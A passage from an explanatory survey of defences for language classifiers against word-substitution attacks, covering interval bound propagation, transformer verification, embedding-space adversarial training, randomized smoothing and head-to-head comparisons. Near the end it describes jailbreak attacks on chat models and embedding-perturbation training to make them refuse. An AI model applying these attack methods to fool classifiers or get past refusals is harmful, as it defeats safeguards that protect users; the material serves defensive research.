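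- They use a faster language model, which takes six words on either side into account instead of one. A substitute is allowed if it lowers the log-probability of that stretch of text by no more than 5.
- They apply the language model only when testing. In training, the set includes all of a word's neighbours, so the model has to withstand more than the test requires.

The first change fixes the set. The language-model filter is lenient. It allows log-probability to drop by 5, so the new wording can be about 150 times less likely than the old. It also checks each substitute with only the original words around it, so two substitutes that each pass may make no sense together. Some substitutes also weaken the sentiment. In one published example, "some of the worst writing" became "some of the toughest writing", which no longer clearly criticizes the script.

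Giving a word and all its neighbours the same embedding would be a simpler way to guarantee that no substitution affects the model, but Jia and colleagues found that it would destroy too much information. If "good" shares an embedding with its neighbours, and they share it with theirs, the groups keep merging. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 end up in a single group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier has to tell these words apart while remaining robust to substitutions between neighbours.

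Another 24,389 words have no neighbours, so an attacker can't replace them and a model can safely rely on them. Jia and colleagues closed part of this loophole by deleting from the reviews every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary, since none of those can have substitutes. They kept the words within the vocabulary that have no neighbours.

### Interval bound propagation

The proof method, interval bound propagation (IBP), came from work on images. An l_∞ ball gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value. From these, IBP computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the first layer, then does the same for each later layer, up to the class scores. The true values always lie within the limits, though the limits may be wider than necessary. If the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limit for every other class, the network classifies every image in the ball correctly.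 According to Gowal and colleagues, computing the limits takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Words don't come with intervals, so Jia and colleagues construct them. If φ(w)_j is the j-th number in the embedding of word w, the limits at position i are

lower_ij = min φ(w)_j and upper_ij = max φ(w)_j, over all w in S(x, i).

This is the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the embeddings of all the permitted words.

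A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds a constant b. It is easiest to describe each interval by its midpoint μ and its radius r, which is half its width. The layer's outputs then have

midpoint Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a text has two words with one-dimensional embeddings. The first can be 0.2 or 0.5 and the second −0.1 or 0.3, and the layer gives them weights of 2 and −1. The midpoints are 0.35 and 0.1, so the output's midpoint is 2 × 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.6. The radii are 0.15 and 0.2, so its radius is 2 × 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.5. The output therefore lies between 0.1 and 1.1.

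The limits are exact in this case, since the four possible texts give outputs of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.1. If a positive output means the correct class, a single calculation has proved the model correct on all four texts, and the same calculation would cover 10^31 texts just as quickly.

Activation functions such as ReLU never decrease as their input increases, so IBP just applies them to both limits. Gowal and colleagues needed little more than this for image classifiers. Text models also multiply varying quantities together and use softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to 1, so Jia and colleagues added rules for both:

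- The smallest and largest values of a product occur at the ends of the two intervals. For one factor between −1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, the four candidates are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the product lies between −4 and 8. Adding up such limits gives limits for a dot product.
- A softmax weight is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the other scores are as low as possible. With two words whose scores both lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 1/(1 + e), about 0.27, and e/(1 + e), about 0.73.

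### Drawing the box in the right place

A box usually contains points that don't correspond to any word. Suppose a word has the embedding (0, 1), its only substitute has (1, 0), and the next layer adds the two numbers. The sum is 1 for both words. But each number in the box ranges from 0 to 1 independently, so the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), and IBP computes a range of 0 to 2 for the sum.

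The looseness disappears if the model adds the numbers for each word before IBP draws the box, because both words are then represented by 1 and the box is a single point. Jia and colleagues build such a step into the model, which passes each word's fixed GloVe vector through a linear layer and a ReLU before IBP draws the box. Training adjusts this layer along with the rest of the network, so it can learn to arrange similar words so that a box fits them tightly.

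With this layer, a convolutional network reached 72.5% certified accuracy on the development reviews, but it reached no more than 52.2% when the layer was left out or the box was drawn before it. After robust training, the boxes were narrower than those around the GloVe vectors for 78.2% of words with substitutes, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

### Training on an upper bound

IBP also gives an upper limit u on the loss over the whole perturbation set. Jia and colleagues choose the model's parameters θ to minimize the sum over training examples z of

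(1 − κ) f(z, θ) + κ u(z, θ),

where f is the ordinary loss on the original text and κ sets the balance. They used κ = 0.8 for film reviews. A review with an ordinary loss of 0.2 and an upper limit of 1 would then contribute 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.84.

Unlike adversarial training, IBP training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can fall because the model becomes more robust or because the bound moves closer to the true loss. Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt to make the bound tight, so this crude method outperformed more precise ones. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the share of test images without a guarantee fell from 78.22% for the previous best method to 67.96%. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, it fell from 19.32% to 8.05%. They computed their own figures using an exact solver with a time limit for each image.

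Training works better when the boxes start small. Gowal and colleagues gradually increase the radius from zero, and Jia and colleagues similarly shrink each box towards the original word's vector and then let it grow. When Jia and colleagues used full-sized boxes from the start, certified accuracy on development reviews fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network and from 68.8% to 46.6% for a simpler model that averages word vectors.

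### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues compared IBP training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly chosen versions of each training text. They then ran the genetic attack within their fixed set. The CNN is a convolutional network, the LSTM processes a text word by word while updating an internal state, and the attention model compares the words of the two SNLI sentences. On SNLI, the attacker can change only the second sentence.

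| Data | Model | Ordinary training, under attack | Augmentation, under attack | IBP training, under attack | IBP training, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Averaged word vectors | 9.6% | 34.6% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| IMDB | CNN | 7.9% | 35.2% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 6.9% | 33.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI | Summed word vectors | 40.5% | 68.5% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI | Attention | 40.3% | 70.8% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

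The robust accuracy of the CNN trained with IBP is between 74.2% and 75.0% on reviews, so only eight of the 1,000 test reviews remain undecided. For the CNN trained with augmentation, the range is 0.3% to 35.2%, because IBP can prove almost nothing about a network that wasn't trained with it.

Augmentation did nearly as well as IBP training on SNLI, where the sentences are short and have few versions. It did far worse on reviews, even with up to 64 versions of each review added. Random versions, like random noise on images, rarely include the changes an attacker would choose.

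Training for the guarantee lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the CNN on reviews and from 83% to 79% for the simpler SNLI model. The robust CNN classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, a smaller share than the ordinary CNN managed on unseen reviews, so overfitting doesn't explain the drop. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help either. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter limits or better optimization might. Some of the loss may also come from the perturbation set itself, because training covers every neighbour without the language-model filter, and a model that must treat "worst" and "toughest" alike has less information to classify with.

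Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds for the robust CNN, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long in robust training as in ordinary training.

The robust CNN's remaining errors also differed from the ordinary CNN's. The genetic attack could make the ordinary CNN call a negative review positive by changing "I've finally found a movie worse than" to "I've finally discovered a movie worse than". When the attack succeeded, the ordinary CNN had been more than 70% confident in its original answer in 92% of cases, compared with only 14% for the robust CNN. Most of the robust CNN's errors were therefore on reviews that were already hard for it to classify. Successful attacks on the robust CNN needed only a couple of substitutions, and making more didn't help when those failed.

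### Limiting the number of substitutions

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, applied IBP to text in the same year but limited the attacker to changing at most δ words or characters. A box around all the substitutes would fit this set poorly, since the box also contains texts in which every word has changed.

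They start instead from the original text and every text that differs from it by one substitution, each represented as a point in embedding space. To allow δ substitutions, they move every point except the original δ times as far from the original. They then take the convex hull of these points, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and call it a simplex. The simplex contains every permitted text. With δ = 2, for example, a text with two substitutions lies halfway between two of the outer points, each representing one of the changes at double strength. IBP passes all the outer points through the first linear layer, takes the lowest and highest value of each unit, and continues with ordinary intervals from there.

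In the example with weights of 2 and −1, suppose the original words are 0.5 and −0.1, so the output is 1.1. Replacing only the first word gives 0.5, and replacing only the second gives 0.7. For one substitution, the simplex gives the exact range, 0.5 to 1.1, while the box still gives 0.1 to 1.1. For two substitutions, doubling the changes gives −0.1 and 0.3, so the simplex gives a range of −0.1 to 1.1, which is wider than the box's. This is because the simplex bound counts every substitution as if it did as much damage as the worst one. The simplex is therefore better suited to attacks that can change a few words in a long text than to attacks that can change every word.

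Huang and colleagues took synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and kept those with the same part of speech as the original word. They also tested a character-based model against typos that replace a character with one from a neighbouring key. With up to three changes, a sentence in their film-review data had at most 5,136 versions for synonyms and 1,436,026 for typos. These sets are small enough to check completely, so the columns for all versions give the exact robust accuracy.

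| Training | Synonyms: clean | Synonyms: HotFlip | Synonyms: all versions | Typos: clean | Typos: HotFlip | Typos: all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Augmentation | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

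For synonyms, adversarial training was nearly as robust as IBP training and kept 3.3 points more clean accuracy, so the case for IBP is weak. For typos, the adversarially trained model looked more robust than the IBP model under the HotFlip attack, with 74.9% accuracy, but its true robust accuracy was 25.8%. An attack can miss more adversarial examples when the perturbation set is larger, and the sets of Jia and colleagues are larger than these by many orders of magnitude.

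Part of the looseness in IBP's bounds comes from the embeddings. When Huang and colleagues replaced GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones, which place synonyms closer together, the number of sentences that IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2%, while clean accuracy fell slightly. Their networks had only a few layers, and they warned that the bounds would probably be looser in deeper ones.

### Why the limits become useless in deep transformers

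IBP bounds each unit separately, without accounting for the units' dependence on the same words. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but IBP treats the two terms as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1. Each layer adds errors of this kind to those from earlier layers.

The intervals can grow quickly through linear layers. A unit that adds 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1 has a radius ten times that of its inputs, because the formula uses |W|, which removes the weights' signs. After six such layers the radius is a million times larger. In the network itself, positive and negative changes mostly cancel, so the activations may hardly move.

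Transformers, the networks behind BERT and today's large language models, make the problem worse. In their attention layers, each position in the text computes a query, a key and a value. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Changing the words can change the queries, keys and values, so IBP has to multiply intervals by intervals. It also bounds each softmax weight separately, ignoring that the weights must sum to 1. In the example with two words, IBP allows both weights to be 0.73 at once. If the scores range from −5 to 5, it allows both to be almost 1 or both to be almost 0.

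Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They let one word's embedding move within an l_2 ball and computed the largest radius at which they could prove the answer correct. They also tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the closest one that changed the answer, since no correct proof can cover a radius larger than that distance. The table gives averages over ten test sentences from each of two sentiment datasets.

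| Data | Layers | Radius proved by IBP | Radius proved by Shi and colleagues | Distance to closest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10^−4 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10^−7 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10^−10 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10^−4 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10^−7 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10^−10 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

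Each added layer shrinks the radius that IBP can prove by a factor of 300 to 1,400 but barely changes the distance to an actual error, so the proof is weaker even though the models are about as robust as before. IBP training might have narrowed the gap between the two distances, as it did for the smaller networks.

### Verifying transformers with linear bounds

Shi and colleagues obtained their much larger radii by writing each limit as a linear function of the input, whereas IBP uses a fixed number. Because the limits are written in terms of x, x − x cancels to 0. A product of two varying quantities isn't linear, so they bound it between two planes. For example, if x and y both lie between 0 and 1, their upper plane for xy is x. This limit is valid, but at x = 0.9 and y = 0.2 it is 0.9, while the product is 0.18.

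Their method still weakens as models get deeper. On Yelp, the radius it proves is 48% of the distance to the closest error for a one-layer model, but only 7% for a three-layer model. They also simplified the models by removing the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization, and they left out BERT because nobody could compute tight bounds for it.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves the planes. In the same example, y is also an upper limit for xy, and at the point above it gives 0.2, which is almost exact. The smaller of x and y would be a better limit than either alone, but it isn't linear, and keeping both planes for every product would make the calculation grow exponentially. The paper therefore uses the mixture (1 − α)x + αy, which is a valid upper limit for any α between 0 and 1. An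 optimizer adjusts α for each product to raise the lower limit on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class.

They tested the method on transformers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. With one layer, it did about as well as the method of Shi and colleagues. It proved radii up to 3.6 times as large with six layers, and up to about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT. Liu and colleagues still describe the verification of transformers as being at "a very early stage".

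These proofs also cover much less than those of Jia and colleagues. Liu and colleagues let one word's embedding move within an l_1 ball while the other words stay fixed. They point out that the result rules out any synonym attack within that ball. However, a word's synonyms may lie outside it, and an attacker may change several words. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) did use substitution sets built like those of Jia and colleagues and limited the number of changes, as Huang and colleagues did, but its transformer had one layer and a hidden size of 64.

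*Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes an earlier verifier that adds the missing condition that softmax weights sum to 1. The paper's own method computes the exact size of the smallest change that fools a transformer. Exact methods avoid loose bounds, but their computing time can grow exponentially with network size.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, concludes that attention is hard to verify because it multiplies a varying query by varying keys, not because of the softmax. If the query stays fixed, an algorithm can efficiently find the exact worst case for one attention head. If the query and the other tokens all vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no efficient exact algorithm is likely to exist.

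Ataei also proves that the worst case can again be computed efficiently if each token comes from a list of substitutes, even when the query varies. So for word substitutions, some of the difficulty comes from the box that makes IBP possible. But the result covers only a single attention head. After the first attention layer, the vector at each position depends on many words, so it no longer comes from its own short list.

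For tokens that vary continuously, Ataei computes limits with a kind of optimization that takes more computation. On the heads of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, these limits were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from linear bounds. The method also guarantees how far the limits can be from the true worst case. Without that guarantee, as Ataei notes, a failed proof could mean either that the model is fragile or that the limits are loose. The limits for separate heads don't yet provide a proof for the whole model.

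As early as 2020, Ye, Gong and Liu obtained guarantees for BERT in *SAFER*. Their method uses the model's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the text instead of computing bounds on values inside the network.

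## Training language models on embedding regions and random substitutions

Interval bounds work only for small networks, and training with them lowers clean accuracy. A simpler defence is to add adversarial texts to the training data. Alzantot and colleagues ran their genetic attack on reviews from the training set, added 1,000 of the altered reviews to that set and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly, but it was no more robust on the test set.

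Adversarial training on images repeats the inner maximization after every update, but Alzantot and colleagues searched for adversarial examples only once, using the original model, which they then replaced. Suppose an attacker may change "good" to "decent" or "solid", and the original model errs on "decent". Training on that version corrects the error, but the next attack can use "solid". Each review has so many permitted versions that a fixed sample will miss almost all of them.

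Repeating the genetic attack throughout training would take too long. Each successful attack on a review took 43.5 seconds on average, so one pass through the 25,000 training reviews would take more than 12 days on one graphics processor. Later defences therefore search among embedding vectors, where gradients make the search fast, or use random substitutions that come with a guarantee.

### A ball around the embeddings

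Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, moved the embeddings of a text within an l_2 ball. They join the vectors of all its words into one long vector s and compute the perturbation

r = −ε g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇_s log p(y | s).

The gradient g points in the direction that most increases the probability of the correct label y. Dividing g by its length and multiplying by −ε gives a step of length ε in the opposite direction. If g is (3, −4), its length is 5, so for ε = 0.5 the perturbation is (−0.3, 0.4). This method is the l_2 counterpart of the fast gradient sign method and also needs only one gradient calculation.

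A network could make such steps harmless by learning very large embeddings. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalize each embedding entry to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the training text.

Most points in the ball don't correspond to any word. On IMDB reviews, a radius of 5 for the whole review worked well. A rescaled vector of 256 numbers typically has a length of about 16, so putting the whole perturbation on one word moves its vector by less than a third of its length. Spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, the perturbation moves each vector by about 0.3. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbed vectors match no word and that an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer, so they present the method as a way to reduce overfitting rather than as a defence.

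The error rate on IMDB fell from 7.39% to 5.91% with a variant of the method that penalizes the difference between the predictions before and after the perturbation. Like the second term of TRADES, this penalty needs no labels, so the variant could also learn from unlabelled reviews. Random noise of the same size helped less, as it had on images.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) takes several gradient steps to find each perturbation, instead of one. Ordinary adversarial training updates the model using only the final perturbation, but each pass through the network can also yield the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients over all the steps and then updates the model once, so the model learns from every perturbation. This raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, from 78.3 to 79.4, whereas adversarial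 training on images usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker who can move embeddings as strictly stronger than one who can only change words, which is true only if the ball is large enough to contain the vectors of the replacement words. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, found a similar gap between accuracy and robustness. Embedding perturbations raised BERT's F1 score on SQuAD from 91.4 to 92.4 in their best version, but helped little against artificial adversarial examples of the kind Jia and Liang had made.

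### The convex hull of the substitutes

A ball of fixed radius can leave out some of a word's substitutes, while the box used in IBP contains a lot of space with no substitutes in it. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) instead trains on the convex hull of the word and its substitutes. For a word at (0, 1) with one substitute at (1, 0), the hull is the line segment between them.

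Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the substitutes' vectors. For the word at position i, with substitutes j, it has the form

v̂_i = Σ_j w_ij v_ij, where w_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_ij = 1.

The attack looks for the weights that cause the highest loss. To keep the weights valid, Dong and colleagues compute them from unrestricted numbers a_ij:

w_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σ_k exp(a_ik).

When a word has one substitute and both numbers are 0, each vector has a weight of one half. If a gradient step raises the first number to 2, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. Any values of a_ij give a point in the hull, so the search needs no projection step.

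A mixture of words is not itself a word, so the method, called Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), penalizes the entropy of the weights, −Σ_j w_ij log w_ij. The entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and largest when the weights are equal, so the penalty draws the search towards actual words. In one test, adding the penalty raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%. The training loss has the same form as that of TRADES.

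The table shows the accuracy of two kinds of network on IMDB reviews under attack. HotFlip training uses the HotFlip attack's gradient estimate to pick real replacement words.

| Training | LSTM, genetic attack | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, genetic attack | CNN, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 0.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| l_2 ball | 20.1% | 11.7% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| HotFlip | 72.5% | 66.7% | 51.2% | 74.1% |
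| IBP | 64.7% | 59.6% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

Training on the l_2 ball gives much weaker protection than the methods that use the substitution lists. HotFlip training does surprisingly well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from searching for new substitutions throughout training, whether or not the search uses a hull. ASCC has the highest accuracy under attack, but unlike IBP, it offers no guarantee of robustness.

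Training on mixtures also changes the embeddings. The worst mixture depends on the vectors of all the substitutes, so each update adjusts those vectors together. An LSTM initialised with embeddings trained this way, with no other defence, reached 73.4% accuracy under attack.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, had already used the hull differently, drawing the mixing weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. One setting determines whether a single word usually gets most of the weight or all the words get similar weights. A gradient search then starts from the random mixture and looks for more damaging ones, and the model trains on every mixture the search visits. For each new text, the model classifies several random mixtures and combines the predictions,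 giving more weight to confident ones.

This last step causes a problem when an attacker changes "good" to "decent", because the program then mixes the neighbours of "decent", some of which may not be neighbours of "good". Zhou and colleagues therefore also train on neighbours of neighbours, at less than half the weight, which slightly lowers clean accuracy. Training can't extend much further than that, because Jia and colleagues had found that following such links far enough connects "good" to "terrible". The method also assumes that every mixture in the hull keeps the text's meaning, which readers can't check because they can't read a mixture.

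### Randomized smoothing for images

Randomized smoothing obtains a guarantee by classifying many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter greatly improved the guarantee in 2019. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses their formula for the certified radius.

Suppose each pixel value receives random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The classifier then gives class A with probability p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. If p_A is larger than p_B, the majority answer remains A for every image within the l_2 distance

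R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

This number comes from the case where the decision boundary is flat and noise carries the image across it 10% of the time. The image must then lie 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.64. An attacker who moves the image that far toward the boundary puts it on the boundary, where half of the noisy copies fall on each side and the vote is tied. By the theorem, no other shape of boundary allows a shorter attack. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the image harder to classify.

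A radius of 0.64 is too small to cover the l_∞ ball of radius 8/255 for CIFAR-10, because the ball's corners are 1.74 from its centre. The certificate is better suited to l_2 attacks.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so programs estimate it from random samples. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues use 50 noisy copies to pick the likely class and 30,000 more to calculate a lower limit on p_A with 99.9% confidence. Using only this limit as p_A gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Even if all 30,000 copies get the same answer, the limit is about 0.9998 and the radius is about 3.5σ. Each certificate takes a lot of computation and has a small chance of being wrong, but it uses only the classifier's answers, so loose bounds inside a deep network don't affect it.

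### Random synonyms, masks and noise for text

Replacing a word can move its embedding a long way, so the image certificate doesn't directly apply to text. Ye, Gong and Liu's method, SAFER, uses random synonym substitutions as its noise. Its guarantee depends on how many random copies the original and altered texts would share.

Suppose "good" has ten equally likely random replacements, "decent" has ten, and eight appear on both lists. If the attacker replaces "good" with "decent", 80% of the random draws can stay the same. Each label's share of the vote can then change by at most 20 percentage points, so a label with 90% keeps at least 70% and still wins. After ten such changes, only 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the draws can be guaranteed to stay the same, so the label is no longer guaranteed to win.

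The guarantee therefore covers many substitutions only if similar words have nearly identical lists. Zhao and colleagues point out that this connects many words with unrelated meanings. As they increased the noise to make SAFER more robust, its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2021, classifies many copies of a text, each with random words hidden, and takes a vote. It doesn't need a synonym list. If an attacker changes three words and RanMASK hides 90% of the words in each copy, all three changes are hidden in about 0.9³, or 73%, of the copies. Those copies are identical to copies of the original text with the same words hidden, so each label's vote share can change by at most 27 points. In a 44-word news story, hiding 90% of the words leaves four or five visible. That may be enough to recognize the topic, but the words that express a review's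 opinion could easily be hidden.

Zhao and colleagues returned to Gaussian noise, adding it to a representation of the whole text. Their method, CISS, uses a small network to turn the text into a vector, and IBP bounds how far any permitted set of substitutions can move that vector. CISS then adds the noise to the vector, and BERT helps classify the noisy versions. The prediction is certified if the smoothing radius is at least as large as the bound from IBP. With σ = 1 and a lower limit of 0.9 on p_A, for example, the radius is 1.28.

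IBP bounds only the small network, so it doesn't have to propagate bounds through BERT's many layers. Training reduces how far substitutions can move the vector and increases the smoothing radius. Zhao and colleagues interpret the noise as removing misleading correlations, such as one between a reviewer's use of jargon and a negative opinion, but the guarantee doesn't depend on this interpretation.

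They compared certified accuracy using the substitution lists of Jia and colleagues, with no language-model filter and no limit on the number of changes.

| Method | Yelp reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| IBP with a small network | 83.81% | 68.60% |
| SAFER with BERT | 80.63% | 69.20% |
| CISS with BERT | 90.58% | 76.45% |

IBP gave no useful bounds when applied to BERT itself. On IMDB, an attack based on ASCC reduced ordinary BERT to 5.68% accuracy and CISS to 78.29%. The robust accuracy of CISS is therefore between about 76%, its certified accuracy, and 78%, apart from the small chance of error in each certificate. CISS lost less clean accuracy than SAFER at the same level of certified accuracy.

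### Comparing the defences under the same attacks

Many of these defences had an advantage in their own tests because they had access to the synonyms the attacker would use. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) removed this advantage in *Searching for an Effective Defender* by using different sources of synonyms for attack and defence. The attacks used counter-fitted vectors or BERT's suggestions, while the defences that needed a synonym list used ordinary GloVe vectors. Every defence used BERT as its classifier.

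The attacks could try up to 50 substitutes per word and change up to 30% of the words in AG News stories or 10% in IMDB reviews. They had a limited number of queries and had to keep the altered text similar to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under two attacks for most of the defences. Augmentation here means adding altered texts from a known attack to the training data.

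| Defence | AG News: clean | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
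| Dirichlet mixtures | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

ASCC reached nearly 80% accuracy under attack in its own paper, but only 19.4% here on IMDB under TextFooler. Differences in the models and attacks may explain some of the drop, but the synonym lists clearly contributed. When Li and colleagues gave the defences the attacker's list on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC, from 28.7% to 44.9% for Dirichlet mixtures and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. These methods protect best against the substitutions used in training, and a real attacker can choose others.

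FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' modification of FreeLB. It removes the limit on the size of the perturbation, so with a fixed step length, the number of steps determines how far the embeddings can move. It also takes more steps, up to 30 on AG News. In a separate test of FreeLB on AG News, raising the radius from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 30.5% to 45.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.9%. The radii that earlier work had used to reduce overfitting were evidently too small for defence.

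RanMASK, the original FreeLB and augmentation all did better than FreeLB++ against BERT-Attack on AG News, although Li and colleagues say that FreeLB++ achieved the highest accuracy on clean and adversarial texts. Augmentation helped in these tests, even though Alzantot and colleagues had gained nothing from it. It helped less on long reviews, as Jia and colleagues had also found, and it depends on knowing the attack in advance.

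Combining random copies by vote can also make a defence look stronger than it is. On AG News under TextFooler, SAFER had an accuracy of 31.8% with the copies' class scores averaged and 78.6% with voting. Attacks like TextFooler keep a substitution if it lowers the score of the correct class. If nearly all the copies vote for the same class, a useful substitution may not change the count, and the attacker gives up on that word. The problem resembles that of hidden gradients on images, so Li and colleagues recommend averaging scores in comparisons. All the figures for SAFER and RanMASK in the table use averages.

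### Recent defences against word substitution

Researchers are still developing defences against word substitution. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both use growth bounds, which limit how much a change to the input can affect the model's output. *S-GBT* aims for certified robustness.

Another approach, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026), detects altered texts by hiding the most important words one at a time and measuring how far the model's representation of the text moves. The representation moved almost twice as far for adversarial texts as for ordinary ones. A small network trained on these measurements told the two apart with 75.5% to 96.8% accuracy, depending on the attack, dataset and model. It was least accurate on BERT-Attack's changes to IMDB reviews. Half the test texts were adversarial,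 so in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer, a larger share of the texts it flagged would be false alarms.

Tuck and Verma tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT. There is much less evidence about defending large language models against synonym attacks, and some of it concerns substitution as a defence. Replacing words in a prompt with synonyms can disrupt attacks meant to make a chat model answer harmful requests, if those attacks depend on exact wording. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports attack success rates of at most 24% with this defence, across four kinds of attack and four models, including GPT-4. But the attackers had prepared their prompts for the undefended models, and prompts designed to survive synonym changes might do better.

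### The embedding ball in large language models

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) used embedding perturbations to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A language model splits text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and each token has an embedding. The perturbation set allowed each token's embedding in a request to move within its own l_2 ball. For most of the models, the ball's radius was between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding.

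Image attacks usually look for any wrong answer, but this one looks for a particular harmful answer. Ten gradient steps change the embeddings to make that answer more likely. Training then raises the probability of a refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer, with the perturbation held fixed. If x is the request, δ the perturbation, y the refusal and ŷ the harmful answer, the loss is

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ).

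A model could minimize this loss by refusing every request, so the method, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations. A second version, CAPO, doesn't need them. It compares the model with a copy from before training and aims for a fixed increase in the model's preference for the refusal. Once the model reaches that increase, the loss no longer rewards moving it further from the original.

CAT and CAPO need much less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searched for actual text to add to each request. R2D2 took 2,570 forward or backward passes through the network to make one adversarial example, and CAT and CAPO take 20. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that the whole training process with CAT or CAPO needs at least 299 times less computation than with R2D2. Neither method has to produce readable text, unlike consistency training on rewritten prompts.

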